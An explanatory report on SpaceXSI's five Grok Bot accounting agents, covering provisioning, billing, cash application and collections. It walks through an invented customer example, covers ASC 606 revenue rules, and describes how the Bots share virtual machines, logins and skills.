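# SpaceXSI's accounting team of five Grok Bots

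## What did SpaceXSI announce?

SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence division of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, says that it is giving jobs in its accounting team to five AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task in several steps. The five agents handle customers' accounts, bills and payments. Accountants call this work contract-to-cash because it runs from a signed customer contract to money received and recorded. SpaceXSI makes the agents and also sells them to other companies under the name Grok Bot.

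*Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (2026), by Annay (Paul) Bains, Will Smerdon and Erin Jenks, appeared on the division's website on 16 November 2026 and introduces the five agents by name. Provisioning Bot checks contracts and opens or closes customers' accounts. Billing Bot checks the contract details and produces the invoices, and Billing Support Bot handles questions about bills. Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot are named after two kinds of work on receivables, the money customers owe on invoices. Cash application means matching incoming payments to the invoices they pay, and collections means getting customers to pay when they are late.

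"Accounting team" is a broad title, since all five jobs concern customers and the money they owe. Bains and colleagues describe the work as running "from provisioning a customer account to collecting payment", which leaves out other accounting tasks such as paying suppliers, running payroll, filing taxes and closing the monthly books.

The Bots also appear on the accounting team's organisation chart. Provisioning Bot reports to Paul, presumably Bains, whose byline includes that name. Billing Bot and Billing Support Bot report to the Billing Lead. Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot report to the Collections and Support Lead. If both leads are people, as the titles suggest, then three people supervise the five Bots, and different people oversee invoicing and incoming payments. It is less clear what "reports to" means for software. It most likely means that the supervisor corrects the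 Bot's instructions, takes the decisions it hands over and answers for its mistakes. If Paul is Bains, one of the authors is describing an operation that includes a Bot they supervise.

### "Own" and "starting to assign"

The announcement is not quite consistent about whether the five Bots have already taken over their accounting jobs. In the summary under the title, Bains and colleagues write that the Bots "each own an accounting job end to end", but two paragraphs later they write that the company is "starting to assign those jobs" to Grok Bots.

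Both statements can be loosely true. SpaceXSI says it has built all five Bots, but it may have only started transferring work to them. The difference matters for judging what the company has shown. A Bot that has done all of a team's invoicing for several months has a record that someone could check, while one that took over its first few customers in October has very little. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on, partly because a company has no obvious reason to understate its own product in an advertisement.

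The summary and the text also differ, to a lesser degree, on when people step in. In the summary, the Bots involve a person only when the work "needs judgment", while in the text they do so for "human judgment or approval". Approval covers many more cases, since a routine invoice may need a signature but no judgment. A Bot that prepares every invoice and then waits for a person to release it would fit the text but hardly the summary. "End to end" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the Bot does every step, or that it follows the job through every step and stops at some of them.

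Bains and colleagues open without giving any volume, error rate or sum of money saved. They write that the Bots let the team take on more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate". This is a modest claim, since it means only that staff numbers are growing more slowly than the work, and the team may still be hiring. They state neither growth rate, so the gap could be large or trivial. The Bots may also not be the only cause, because a billing department's workload can outgrow its staff for other reasons. For example, a few big contracts can bring in more revenue than many small ones and need fewer invoices.

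### From xAI to SpaceXSI

SpaceXSI has had three names in less than a year. Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX, launched it in 2023 as xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. The company took an early interest in finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok* reported that xAI was offering bankers up to $100 an hour to teach the chatbot their trade. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the company's training team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science.

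SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026. By 27 February, the news site The Information had an organisation chart of the merged business, Wayt's *SpaceX and xAI*, which listed more than 50 executives and noted a reorganisation of xAI's senior leadership. The changes continued in June, when a SpaceX engineer from Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, took over the team that trains Grok. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) linked the appointment to Musk's growing reliance on trusted SpaceX executives as the company prepared to go public.

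SpaceX had filed the registration document for that sale in May, and the shares began trading in June. Because SpaceXSI is part of SpaceX, the invoices its accounting Bots produce and the payments they match feed into the accounts of a company with public shareholders.

Days after the listing, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, an AI coding tool. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, reported the agreement on 16 June and expected the merger to close in the third quarter. The merger took effect on 14 August, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. SpaceX's regulatory filing of the same day supports this date, and SpaceXSI also uses it. The Chinese outlet TMTPost summarised the filing in *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, reporting that Cursor's shareholders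 received about 389 million SpaceX shares. The headline of SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) had put the company at the last regulatory steps on 12 August, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported the purchase as final on 15 August.

Bloomberg still called the division "xAI" on 9 June, but by 11 August the division was calling itself SpaceXAI. In a September speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Donald Trump declared that United States documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". On 4 October, an X user asked Musk about renaming the division to match. Musk answered that "we will make that change", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported, but gave no timetable. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump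 directive*, noted that this was another rebranding only months after Musk had folded xAI into SpaceX. Before the end of October, the company had introduced a "SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network", using the full name that SpaceXSI abbreviates.

The division's web pages are a poor guide to this chronology. SpaceXSI's *Security Engineer, GRC Fintech & Financial Services* (2026), a job advertisement dated 29 July, uses the new name more than two months before Musk agreed to adopt it. Two company posts from late September also use it. Someone evidently edited the older pages later. Changing a name is harmless, but the date on a company post shows only when the post first appeared, and its current wording may be newer.

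### The product and its seller

Grok Bot went on sale on 11 August 2026, about three months before the accounting announcement. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) described "AI teammates you can give real work to". These agents have their own computers in the cloud, sign in to the programs an office already uses, and return when something needs approval. Each agent is called a Bot and has a name, a job and a lasting memory. The company wrote that it had first built Grok Bot as an internal prototype, and one of its in-house examples was a Bot that processed invoices arriving by email. Those were presumably bills from suppliers, so the work was the reverse of what Billing Bot does. The product was in beta, or still being tested, and large companies had to join a waiting list. They got their own version on 3 September, when SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) added controls over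 what Bots can reach and records of what they do. On 28 September SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) introduced the kind that the accountants use, which a whole team shares, with the same instructions and connected programs for everyone. SpaceXSI may well have used Team Bots internally before it sold them, but they had been public for only seven weeks when it made the accounting announcement.

Grok Bot went on sale three days before the Cursor merger took effect, but Cursor subscribers were among its first eligible customers. Constellation Research, a firm of technology analysts, described it in *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* as apparently the first product of the combined companies and as part of SpaceX's push to sell to businesses. That push continued in October, when the company signed up more than 130 consultancies, software makers and other firms for early access to its partner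 network, according to Kovar (2026) in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*. Some of them will install Grok for customers, and others will connect it to the programs those customers already have.

The accounting announcement is part of the same effort. It has two buttons above its first paragraph, one for downloading Grok Bot and another for contacting sales, and the second leads to Cursor's website. Bains and colleagues work for the company that profits if readers are impressed by the Bots, and they chose which facts to report. Nothing about this is improper or hidden.

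The post is also one of a series, so readers can compare what different departments chose to disclose. On 22 September, in a post about customer support, SpaceXSI (2026) reported a 175 per cent rise in support tickets with no new hires. It also said that the support team's Bot could at first write only internal notes, and that a person had to approve every change it proposed. On 20 October, Bowie and Hopkinson (2026) wrote in *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* that a Bot had cleared 204 support tickets in about ten minutes on 18 September, after a support engineer had reviewed and approved the batch. The company produced and selected these figures, and the second describes a single good day, but both are specific enough for someone with access to the records to check.

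Other posts in the series open more like the accounting one, describing the Bots without giving a measured result. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) presents three Team Bots that research customers, prepare prices and help staff review unusual contract terms. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) describes one that answers questions about the company's data. The lack of numbers in the accounting post's opening is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong there. Still, such numbers would be easy to produce for accounting. A billing department ordinarily knows how many invoices it sent last month, how many it had to correct and how long customers took to pay. Comparing those figures with the same ones from before the Bots arrived would give a first idea of whether the Bots had made any difference.

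## What does each Bot do between contract and payment?

Each of the five Bots depends on the work done before its own, so an early mistake can pass through several jobs before anyone notices it. Except where a source is named, the steps below are ordinary accounting practice, and SpaceXSI's Bots may do some of them differently.

Alder Freight, an invented customer, buys 200 seats (access for 200 employees) at $40 each a month for one year, a total of $96,000. It also buys a $6,000 setup service. The contract starts on 1 January, and SpaceXSI sends two invoices that day, one for the seats and one for the setup, both payable within 30 days. The prices are also invented, and the example leaves out sales tax.

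### The sales team's contract

By the time a contract is signed and the chain begins, the sales team has settled most of what the accountants need. Wang and colleagues describe a Quote Bot that produces price proposals and prepares order forms in the sales team's pricing software. The order form is usually the part of a contract that matters most to a billing department, because it lists the products, quantities, prices and dates. A Deal Bot then helps the Deal Desk, the staff who review unusual terms and approve deals.

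Unusual contract terms create a lot of accounting work. A customer might negotiate two free months, 60 days to pay instead of 30, or a right to cancel halfway through the year. The free months change the invoice, the longer deadline changes the date of the first reminder, and the right to cancel can change how much the seller may count as income. *Revenue Manager*, Duke Capital Partners' copy of an xAI job advertisement, says the manager reviews non-standard deals with the sales and legal staff to settle how to account for them. At least when xAI was recruiting for that job, it wanted a person to check how such contracts affected the accounts.

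Alder's contract has no unusual terms. The first quote for the setup service was $5,000, but Alder then asked for a second training session, and the price in the signed contract rose to $6,000. Alder's purchasing office did not update its purchase order, the document that authorises its finance staff to pay, so the purchase order still shows $5,000.

### Provisioning

Provisioning Bot first checks the contract. This usually means confirming that both sides have signed it, that the customer's legal name is correct, and that the order form gives a product, a quantity, a start date and an end date. A careful clerk also looks for an existing account, since another of the customer's departments may have bought something earlier.

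If nothing is missing, the next step is to open the account. Alder gets 200 seats from 1 January to 31 December, and one of its employees can invite the other users. This changes the customer record, which contains the legal name, billing address and payment terms. It also changes the subscription record, which controls what the customer can use and until when.

Closing an account needs more care, because a customer that loses access by mistake may have to stop work. Before closing one, a clerk checks that the contract has ended and that the customer has not renewed under a new contract and has had time to retrieve its data. The billing record has to stay open after the account closes, because a former customer can still owe money on its last invoice.

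The usual mistakes are wrong quantities, wrong dates, duplicate accounts, and accounts in the name of the wrong company within a corporate group. How soon someone notices a mistake depends largely on whether it hurts the customer or SpaceXSI. If the Bot opens only 150 of Alder's 200 seats, 50 employees cannot sign in and somebody complains that morning. If it opens 250, Alder has little reason to complain, and SpaceXSI gives away $2,000 of access a month. A missed closing date can also go unnoticed. The former customer keeps its access for free or, if billing continues too, receives invoices that it refuses to pay.

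Provisioning Bot probably deals with larger customers on negotiated contracts, for whom someone has to turn a signed document into settings. At many software companies, a customer types in a card number and the system opens the account automatically, with no contract to check. The accountants have a reason to care about this work because the date on which a customer gets access usually determines when the company starts to earn its fee.

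### Billing

Billing Bot starts from the contract and the new account. The most important details are the price after any discount, the quantity, the dates (including how often to bill) and the payment terms. Alder has agreed to pay for the whole year in advance, so its seat invoice is for $96,000. If the Bot misread the contract as requiring monthly billing, the invoice for the same seats would be for $8,000.

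A contract with a fixed number of seats is easy to bill. SpaceX's *Accountant, Revenue*, a job advertisement for the AI division, also mentions usage-based billing for the Grok API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to Grok. The contract for that service sets a price, but the quantity depends on how much the customer uses. Billing Bot would need a meter reading for the right period and the right price for that level of use. A faulty meter would produce a wrong invoice even if the Bot had read the contract perfectly.

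After the invoices go out, the receivables ledger, which records what customers owe, has two new entries for Alder, $96,000 for seats and $6,000 for setup. Mistakes at this stage include missing a discount, sending a second copy of an invoice under a new number, and billing someone who has left the customer's company. Another mistake, leaving out the purchase order number, is a common cause of delay because large companies often refuse to process an invoice without one. They don't always tell the supplier, who may not notice the problem until 30 days pass without payment.

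The customer may also catch a wrong amount before it pays. In *BILL Launches New Suite of AI Capabilities*, a press release published by PYMNTS, the payment software company BILL says it flagged about $1.5 billion in payments in its 2026 financial year, and gives the example of a supplier's invoice for the wrong amount. The total includes both simple mistakes and payments that were merely unusual, so it doesn't show how often invoices are wrong. It does suggest that buyers' software increasingly checks for sellers' billing errors.

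When a customer has already received a wrong invoice, accountants normally issue a credit note, which reduces what the customer owes, instead of deleting the invoice. They send a new invoice if the customer needs one. Anyone who looks at the account later can see both the error and the correction.

Rival products automate much of the same work. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Ramp launches receivables tool to track incoming cash* that Ramp, a New York finance software company, launched one in September that turns contracts and purchase orders into draft invoices. Ramp's chief product officer calls these "ready-to-review invoices", so a person is meant to look at them. Bains and colleagues write only that Billing Bot "generates invoices" and don't say whether a person reviews them.

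### Why an invoice is not revenue

On the day SpaceXSI sends Alder the two invoices, it has earned almost none of the $102,000, because it still owes Alder a year of access and a setup service. Accountants therefore record the $102,000 both as a receivable, which is money Alder owes, and as a liability called deferred revenue, which is the amount billed for work not yet done.

The liability shrinks as SpaceXSI provides access. Each month, $8,000 moves from deferred revenue to revenue, so after three months the company has earned $24,000 from the seats and still owes $72,000 worth of access. The payment date doesn't affect this, so January's revenue from the seats is $8,000 whether Alder pays in January or April.

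Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a company identifies the contract, lists the separate goods and services it has promised, and works out the total price. It then divides the price among those goods and services, and counts each share as revenue when it delivers that item. This is simple for Alder's seats but harder for the setup fee, because the fee's treatment depends on whether the setup is a separate service.

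The standard has two tests for this, and a service must pass both. The customer must be able to benefit from the service on its own or together with things it already has or can easily get. The service must also be distinct within the contract, meaning the seller isn't just using it as an input to something larger. Training sessions that an outside consultant could also give, for software that works without them, would probably pass. Creating the account on SpaceXSI's own system would not, because it gives Alder nothing it could use without the seats.

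If Alder's setup is a separate service and SpaceXSI completes it in January, SpaceXSI records $14,000 in revenue that month ($8,000 for seats and $6,000 for setup) and $8,000 in each later month. If the setup is not separate, the fee is in effect an advance payment for access, and SpaceXSI spreads the whole $102,000 over the year at $8,500 a month. The company can spread the fee over more than a year if not having to pay it again gives customers a strong enough reason to renew.

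The revenue recorded for each service does not always match its invoiced price. Suppose that SpaceXSI normally sold the same setup for $12,000 and had cut the price to win the deal. The normal prices would then be $96,000 for the seats and $12,000 for the setup, or $108,000 together. ASC 606 would require SpaceXSI to divide Alder's $102,000 in the same proportion, with about $90,667 going to the seats and $11,333 to the setup. The invoices would not change, but monthly revenue from the seats would fall to about $7,556.

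None of the five Bots is assigned revenue accounting. According to SpaceX, the accountant it wants to hire will calculate revenue from usage, subscriptions and agreements with large companies, prepare the accounting entries, and help to build the revenue accounting function "from the ground up". Duke Capital Partners also has the xAI manager apply ASC 606 to contracts that, like Alder's, combine several products or services. Ramp's product also draws up schedules for recognising revenue, which the five Bots do not appear to do. Even if people do all of SpaceXSI's revenue accounting, they take their dates and amounts from records the Bots made.

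### Billing support

On 12 January someone in Alder's finance office writes to ask what the setup fee covers. Billing Support Bot handles messages like this one. It usually starts by working out which customer and invoice the message concerns. It then needs the order form, because an invoice may show only "setup service" and a price. Alder's order form lists a connection to the company's sign-in system, an import of its user list, and two training sessions. The Bot sends this list to Alder and saves the exchange.

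The ledger stays the same, and Alder still owes $102,000. Only the customer's history changes, which matters if somebody else has to deal with Alder later. If Alder had objected to the fee instead of asking about it, a company would usually mark the invoice as disputed so that nobody sends reminders until it has looked into the objection.

*Sr. Accountant, AI Operations*, Future Ventures' copy of a SpaceX job advertisement, describes the human version of this job. The accountant is the "first line of response" for questions about receivables and collections that arrive by email or through a ticketing system. The accountant resolves them independently, escalates only when it is "genuinely required", and documents every customer interaction, dispute and resolution. Bains and colleagues describe the Bots as working in a similar way. The advertisement also shows that one SpaceX employee may cover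 work that the company has divided between Billing Support Bot and Collections Bot.

The most obvious mistake in billing support is to answer from the wrong document, such as an old quote or another customer's contract. A more expensive mistake is to promise something. If a Bot tells a customer "we will take that off your bill", it may be making an offer nobody approved. The customer will probably deduct the money from its next payment, and the error will appear weeks later as an unexplained shortfall.

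SpaceXSI's customer support department provides some evidence of how the company dealt with this kind of risk. The Bot there at first wrote only internal notes. SpaceXSI later added tests of its work and a trace of every run, so that staff could see where it had gone wrong. Billing answers are in one way easier to check than most support answers, because a contract or an invoice usually shows whether the answer is right.

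The Bot's list of services correctly answered Alder's question about the setup fee, but it did not clear up the misunderstanding behind it. Alder had asked because its purchase order showed $5,000. An experienced clerk might have wondered why a customer was asking about a fee it had agreed to a few weeks earlier, and might have added the amount and the contract date to the reply. The Bot's reply included neither, and Alder's finance staff approved the payment with the old figure for the setup.

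### Cash application

On 30 January a transfer of $101,000 arrives from Alder. Cash Applications Bot has to decide which invoices this money pays. Its input is a bank statement line, which may show little more than an amount, a date and a shortened payer name. The customer may also send a remittance advice, a note listing the invoices it is paying.

The Bot would ordinarily start with the clearest evidence, the payer and any invoice numbers, then compare the amount with individual invoices and combinations of them. Alder's transfer matches neither the $96,000 seat invoice nor the $6,000 setup invoice, and it is $1,000 less than their total. Alder's remittance advice lists both invoice numbers, with $96,000 for the seats and $5,000 for the setup. The Bot can therefore mark the seat invoice as paid and apply the other $5,000 to the setup invoice, which leaves $1,000 open.

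Without that note, the Bot would have to guess or ask. It could pay off the setup invoice first and apply the remaining $95,000 to the seats. Alder would still owe $1,000, but the debt would appear to be for its subscription. The next reminder would then concern the wrong invoice, which matters because a company is more likely to threaten to cut off access over an unpaid subscription than over a disputed part of a setup fee.

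Many companies let a clerk write off small differences and close the invoice, so that a $20 bank charge does not keep a large invoice open for months. A $1,000 shortfall would normally be far above the limit for this, and writing it off would give up money that the customer may well owe. The invoice should stay open, with a note that Alder paid $5,000 of the $6,000 without giving a reason.

This step increases the bank balance by $101,000 and reduces Alder's debt from $102,000 to $1,000. Revenue does not change, because the company earns it by providing the service.

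Errors in cash application can leave customer accounts wrong even when the bank balance is right. If the Bot credits Alder Freight's transfer to another customer, Alder Foods, the ledger total still matches the bank total. Alder Freight then gets a reminder for bills it has paid, and Alder Foods gets none, even if it is late. Money that the Bot cannot match sits in a holding account, and the customer who sent it appears not to have paid.

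Companies already use software for much of this work. Microsoft's *Credit and Cash Collections* describes tools that its finance and finance IT staff built to support the process from invoice creation onward, including automatic cash application. Ramp's product also matches payments to invoices. Bacudo quoted a Ramp customer, Ian Mackey of SciComm Media, who said that every invoice status had been accurate and that the company had needed no manual reconciliation. One satisfied customer quoted in a report on a product launch is weak evidence of how such software handles a payment like Alder's.

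### Collections

Alder's two invoices are due on 31 January, so the remaining $1,000 is overdue on 1 February. Collections Bot normally works from an ageing report, a list of unpaid invoices sorted by how late they are. Accountants typically group the invoices into those up to 30 days overdue, 31 to 60, 61 to 90, and more than 90. They sort by age because older debts are generally harder to collect and a long delay often has a cause other than forgetfulness.

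Late payment is common enough to make this a large job. Bacudo reported that Ramp cited data showing that 43 per cent of the value of American business-to-business invoices was overdue last year. Ramp has reason to prefer a large number because it sells software for collecting such debts, and "overdue" includes an invoice paid a day late. Mackey, the satisfied Ramp customer, said that before the company used Ramp, a single late payment could take 20 or 30 emails.

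Before sending a reminder, a good collector checks whether the customer has paid in the last few days, disputed the bill, or promised a payment date. The reminder should also fit the case. Alder has paid most of its setup invoice, so a standard message saying it failed to pay would be wrong. A better one would thank Alder for the $101,000, show how SpaceXSI applied it, and ask about the $1,000 still open.

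Alder replies that the price was $5,000. The Collections Bot now needs the signed contract, and the old quote and the 12 January conversation would also help. According to SpaceXSI, Bots can message each other and share context, but a Bot starts with no access and can reach only the accounts a user has signed it into. So whether the Collections Bot can see the earlier conversation would depend on how the team has set it up. If it can, it may notice that Alder was asking about this fee before paying.

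The Bot sends Alder the page with the $6,000 price and the second training session. Alder accepts this and says it will pay the rest by 20 February. The Bot records the amount, the date and who made the promise, and stops sending reminders until that date. The ledger does not change until Alder pays. When the $1,000 arrives, Cash Applications Bot matches it to the setup invoice, which is then closed. If it does not arrive by the promised date, the Bot has reason to follow up sooner and more firmly.

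If Alder had an email in which a salesperson agreed to $5,000, SpaceXSI would have to choose between insisting on the signed contract and issuing a credit note for $1,000. A person, rather than a Bot, would probably make that decision. A credit note would close the invoice without further payment and reduce the contract price, and therefore the total revenue, to $101,000.

A seller of online services can also suspend a customer that does not pay. AuditFriendly's *Accountant, Ai Operations*, another copy of a SpaceX advertisement, mentions established procedures for collecting, suspending services and escalating cases. Future Ventures adds that the senior accountant should communicate early about accounts close to the threshold for escalation or suspension. Since Provisioning Bot closes accounts, a suspension may have to go back to it at the start of the chain. A rule that looked only at the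 age of the invoice could suspend Alder, which would be a poor response to a customer that has paid 99 per cent of what it owed.

The senior accountant and the less experienced one are also both meant to watch days sales outstanding (DSO), a rough measure of how long customers take to pay. DSO is the amount customers owe divided by credit sales over a recent period, multiplied by the number of days in that period. A company that is owed $3 million after selling $9 million worth on credit in 90 days has a DSO of 30 days. DSO can improve for bad reasons. If a collector gives a credit note to everyone who complains, DSO falls because customers owe less.

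The usual mistakes in collections are chasing an invoice that the customer has already paid, ignoring a dispute, and forgetting a promise. A company often discovers an error in billing or cash application from a customer's annoyed reply to a reminder, so a Collections Bot that only sent the next reminder would waste valuable information. Such replies are one reason somebody has to connect the departments involved. AuditFriendly's *Sr. Accountant, Ai Operations* describes the senior billing job as the "connective tissue" between sales, legal, revenue accounting, collections and other departments. Microsoft also lists tools that predict late payments and disputes, which in principle let a collector contact a customer before the due date.

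### How a wrong contract term spreads

Suppose Provisioning Bot misreads the 200 seats in Alder's contract as 250, and Billing Bot takes the number from the new account without checking the contract. This time, Alder pays the full $102,000 it agreed to, which keeps the sums simple.

| Step | Correct reading: 200 seats | Wrong reading: 250 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Account with 200 seats | Account with 250 seats |
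| Billing | Invoices for $96,000 and $6,000 | Invoices for $120,000 and $6,000 |
| Monthly revenue from seats | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Billing support | No complaint | Alder disputes $24,000 |
| Cash application | Nothing left open | $24,000 left open |
| Collections | No reminder | Reminders for $24,000 |

The wrong records all match, so comparing the invoice with the account would only show 250 seats in both. If Billing Support Bot looked only at the account, it would tell Alder that the bill was correct. Somebody has to check the signed contract to find the error. The company then has to remove 50 seats, issue a credit note for $24,000 and reverse $2,000 of revenue for each month it has already reported.

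Bains and colleagues say that both Provisioning Bot and Billing Bot check the contract. If each actually reads the signed document, Billing Bot should catch an isolated mistake by Provisioning Bot, which is one reason to keep the jobs separate. The second check would help less with an ambiguous clause, because two Bots running on the same AI model might well misread it in the same way, and might do so on every contract that contains it. An error of $2,000 a month on one customer hardly matters to a company of SpaceX's size, but the same error on 300 similar contracts comes to $600,000 a month.

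This error would probably not last long because Alder had a reason to object, but an error in Alder's favour could last all year. If both sides signed an order form with a price of $30 a seat instead of $40, the seat invoice would be for $72,000 and Alder would pay it. Every Bot could then do its job correctly, with no dispute, open balance or reminder, while SpaceXSI received $24,000 less than intended. Nobody could spot the mistake from the contract alone, because a $30 price would look exactly like a discount. Somebody would have to compare the contract with the price list and the Deal Desk's record of approved discounts.

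## How does a Grok Bot carry out the work?

To compare Alder's price with the price list, a Bot has to open the signed contract, the list and the Deal Desk's record of discounts, which a company may keep in three different programs. SpaceXSI and Cursor, the coding business that SpaceX bought in August, both publish documentation on how Grok Bots get into these programs and what they do there. This documentation covers Grok Bots in general, and the accounting team may have set up its five differently.

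### One computer for all of a user's Bots

A Grok Bot works on a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but runs on a server in a data centre. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, an overview of the product, the virtual machine has a browser, file storage and a terminal for running programs by typed commands. The user's laptop or phone only shows the conversation, results and approval requests, so work continues after the user closes the laptop. Files, logins and browser sessions stay on the virtual machine between tasks, so a Bot that used the billing system yesterday can usually carry on today without a new login.

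The computer is persistent, but some of what is on it can be lost. An update that rebuilds it keeps the files and logins but removes any programs the Bots have installed, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*. If the computer fails before it can save, the most recent changes are lost. An accounting team would lose little in such a failure if its Bots recorded payments directly in the ledger, which is stored elsewhere, but it could lose a half-finished spreadsheet.

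Each user gets one computer, and all of that user's Grok Bots share its files, logins and browser sessions, although SpaceXAI advertised the Bots in August as having "their own computer". Each Bot has its own screen, so several can work at the same time, but Cursor warns that the screens are "not security boundaries". If an accountant signs in to the bank's website so that one Bot can match payments, the accountant's other Bots can use that login too. Deleting a Bot doesn't remove the files and logins it used.

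In the independent guide *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, Copes (2026) says the main thing to remember when setting up Bots is that they share a computer. This makes cooperation easy, because one Bot can open a file another has saved, but it also means that creating a second Bot does nothing to protect a password or file already on the computer. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* advises creating a separate user account for work that needs its own logins. Hardware-level separation between users' computers prevents one user's Bots from reaching another user's machine.

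### Connected apps and websites

A Bot can use business software through a connected app, which SpaceXSI also calls a connector or plugin, or through the software's website. A connected app lets the Bot send structured requests directly to the software. On a website, the Bot clicks and types as a person would. SpaceXSI and Cursor both recommend using a connected app when one is available because it is more reliable.

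For example, to set Alder's account to 200 seats through a connected app, the Bot sends a request that names the customer, the field and the new value, and the program either accepts it or returns an error. To make the same change on the website, the Bot has to find the customer, open the right page, recognise the seats field, replace the old number and save. A slow page, a pop-up or a redesign can make it click in the wrong place or leave without saving.

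Small risks also add up over a long task. If a Bot needed 20 actions on a website and each worked 99 per cent of the time, all 20 would work only about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a single request with the same success rate. The 99 per cent figure is invented, and a Bot that checked its work would catch some failures.

Some websites also try to keep automated visitors out. They may block traffic from cloud computers, end a login early or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to prove that the visitor is human. According to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, the Bot should hand such steps to the user instead of trying to get around them. This could hold up a routine that runs at night. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2 November 2026) describes Bots as faster and more reliable at using a browser than they were in the beta.

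A connected app doesn't make the Bot better at reading a contract. If the Bot misreads 200 seats as 250, the app will record 250 without showing an error.

Both routes are meant to keep passwords away from the Bot so that it can't reveal them. For a connected app, Cursor's servers hold an access token, which stands in for the password, and the Bot can use the app without receiving the token. On a website, the Bot can fill in a login from Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and payment cards, without seeing the login details. The user handles steps such as single sign-on. The Bot can still do whatever the login permits.

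Blocking a connected app doesn't block the same program's website. To keep Bots out of the bank, for instance, an administrator has to block both the app and the website. Only Cursor's Enterprise plan includes the network controls for blocking the website.

### What a team shares in a Team Bot

A personal Bot works for one user, while a Team Bot works for everyone with whom its owner shares it. SpaceXSI lists four things that a Team Bot brings together:

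- **Context** is the files, instructions and skills for the job. Collections Bot might have the company's rules on late payment.
- **Plugins** connect it to programs such as Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records. Each person can connect their own account, or the team can set up one for everybody.
- **Credentials** give it access to outside services that have no plugin.
- **Memories** are what it keeps from earlier work, such as a team's preferred wording for a reminder.

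Each person's chat with the Bot is private, even from the Bot's owner and its Managers, the people with permission to change the Bot. The Bot keeps separate memories of its work with each person. Everyone shares its skills and the files, apps and credentials that the owner or a Manager has added. The team can also use the Bot in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. Everyone in the channel sees its answers.

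In a private chat, according to SpaceXSI, a Grok Bot usually works on the computer of the person chatting with it. It can use that person's connected accounts after asking, and the work counts towards that person's usage allowance. In Slack channels and group chats, the Bot works on its own computer.

How much the five accounting Bots share may depend on how people use them. If an accountant chats privately with all five, they usually work on that accountant's computer, with the same files and logins. If the team uses them only in Slack channels, each should have its own computer. The organisation chart shows the Bots as five separate boxes, but it doesn't show whether they share a computer.

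A Manager can also share a personal login with everyone who uses the Bot, but only if an administrator allows it, and the setting is off by default. Once it is on, they all act through the Manager's account, even when the Bot changes a record. The accounting software would then presumably show the Manager's name beside a change that someone else requested.

### Teaching a Bot a job

Billing Bot probably differs from Collections Bot mostly in its instructions. Reusable instructions are called skills. A skill for opening an account might list the details to find in the contract, the order of the steps and when to stop. Cursor recommends that a skill also include a way to check the result. For example, the Bot could reopen the finished record and compare it with the contract.

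A routine sets when one Bot does a job. It can run on a schedule, such as every weekday at 8:00, or after an event, such as a new Slack message. Cursor advises against broad triggers like "every new message", because the Bot would react to irrelevant messages and use up the allowance. A routine also needs a rule for missing information. If the bank's data has not arrived, Cash Applications Bot should report that instead of matching payments against yesterday's list.

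A user can create a skill by writing it, asking the Bot to save the method it has just used, or demonstrating the task. To demonstrate, the user opens the Bot's computer and does the task in the browser while the Bot records the visible actions, without sound, for up to ten minutes. The Bot then drafts a skill from the recording.

A demonstration usually covers one ordinary case. If an accountant shows how to match a payment that fits an invoice exactly, the recording doesn't show what to do about Alder's missing $1,000. It also may not explain the accountant's choices. If the accountant skips an invoice because the customer has disputed it, the recording may show only that the invoice was skipped. Cursor therefore treats the result as a draft and tells users to add decision rules and instructions for failures, then test it on a safe example.

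In its launch announcement, SpaceXAI quoted a salesperson called Bennett who had shown a Bot a workflow once and now trusted it "to run forever", without checking its work. That may be fine for some sales tasks, but it would be a poor way to set up invoicing, and SpaceXAI doesn't recommend it in its own instructions.

Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* describes a slower approach. The user gives the Bot one real but safe task and corrects the result until it is good enough. The user then saves the method as a skill, tries it on a second example, and creates a routine only after deciding what should happen when something fails. Actions with serious consequences outside the company still need approval. Testing also needs care because a test run does real work, so testing a billing routine could send a customer a real invoice.

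The example closest to accounting in *Grok Bot use cases* is an expense manager. It matches receipts to expenses, flags missing categories and breaches of company policy, and drafts one message to each employee who needs to supply something. Under the sample instructions, it may not send the messages or change any reimbursement. Cursor suggests asking for totals that agree with the expense system, and for the relevant policy passage beside each exception. Cash Applications Bot could work in much the same way, matching bank receipts to invoices. It would need further permissions to finish the job by updating the ledger.

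A shared Bot needs someone to keep its skills up to date. At SpaceXSI, data scientists do this for the Data Bot, which answers questions about the company's data. Xu, who introduced the Bot in November, writes that the data science team was too small to answer every question and had become a bottleneck. The data scientists wrote what they knew about the data, including its limitations, into skills that the Bot uses when it searches the company's data warehouse, a database used for analysis. They maintain these skills for everyone and are shifting more of their work towards improving the Bot.

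The accounting team could work the same way, with the Billing Lead correcting a billing skill once for everyone who uses Billing Bot. But a mistake in a shared skill also reaches everyone who uses it. Wrong answers from a bad Data Bot skill would be serious, but a bad Billing Bot skill could produce wrong invoices for every customer the bot handled until somebody noticed.

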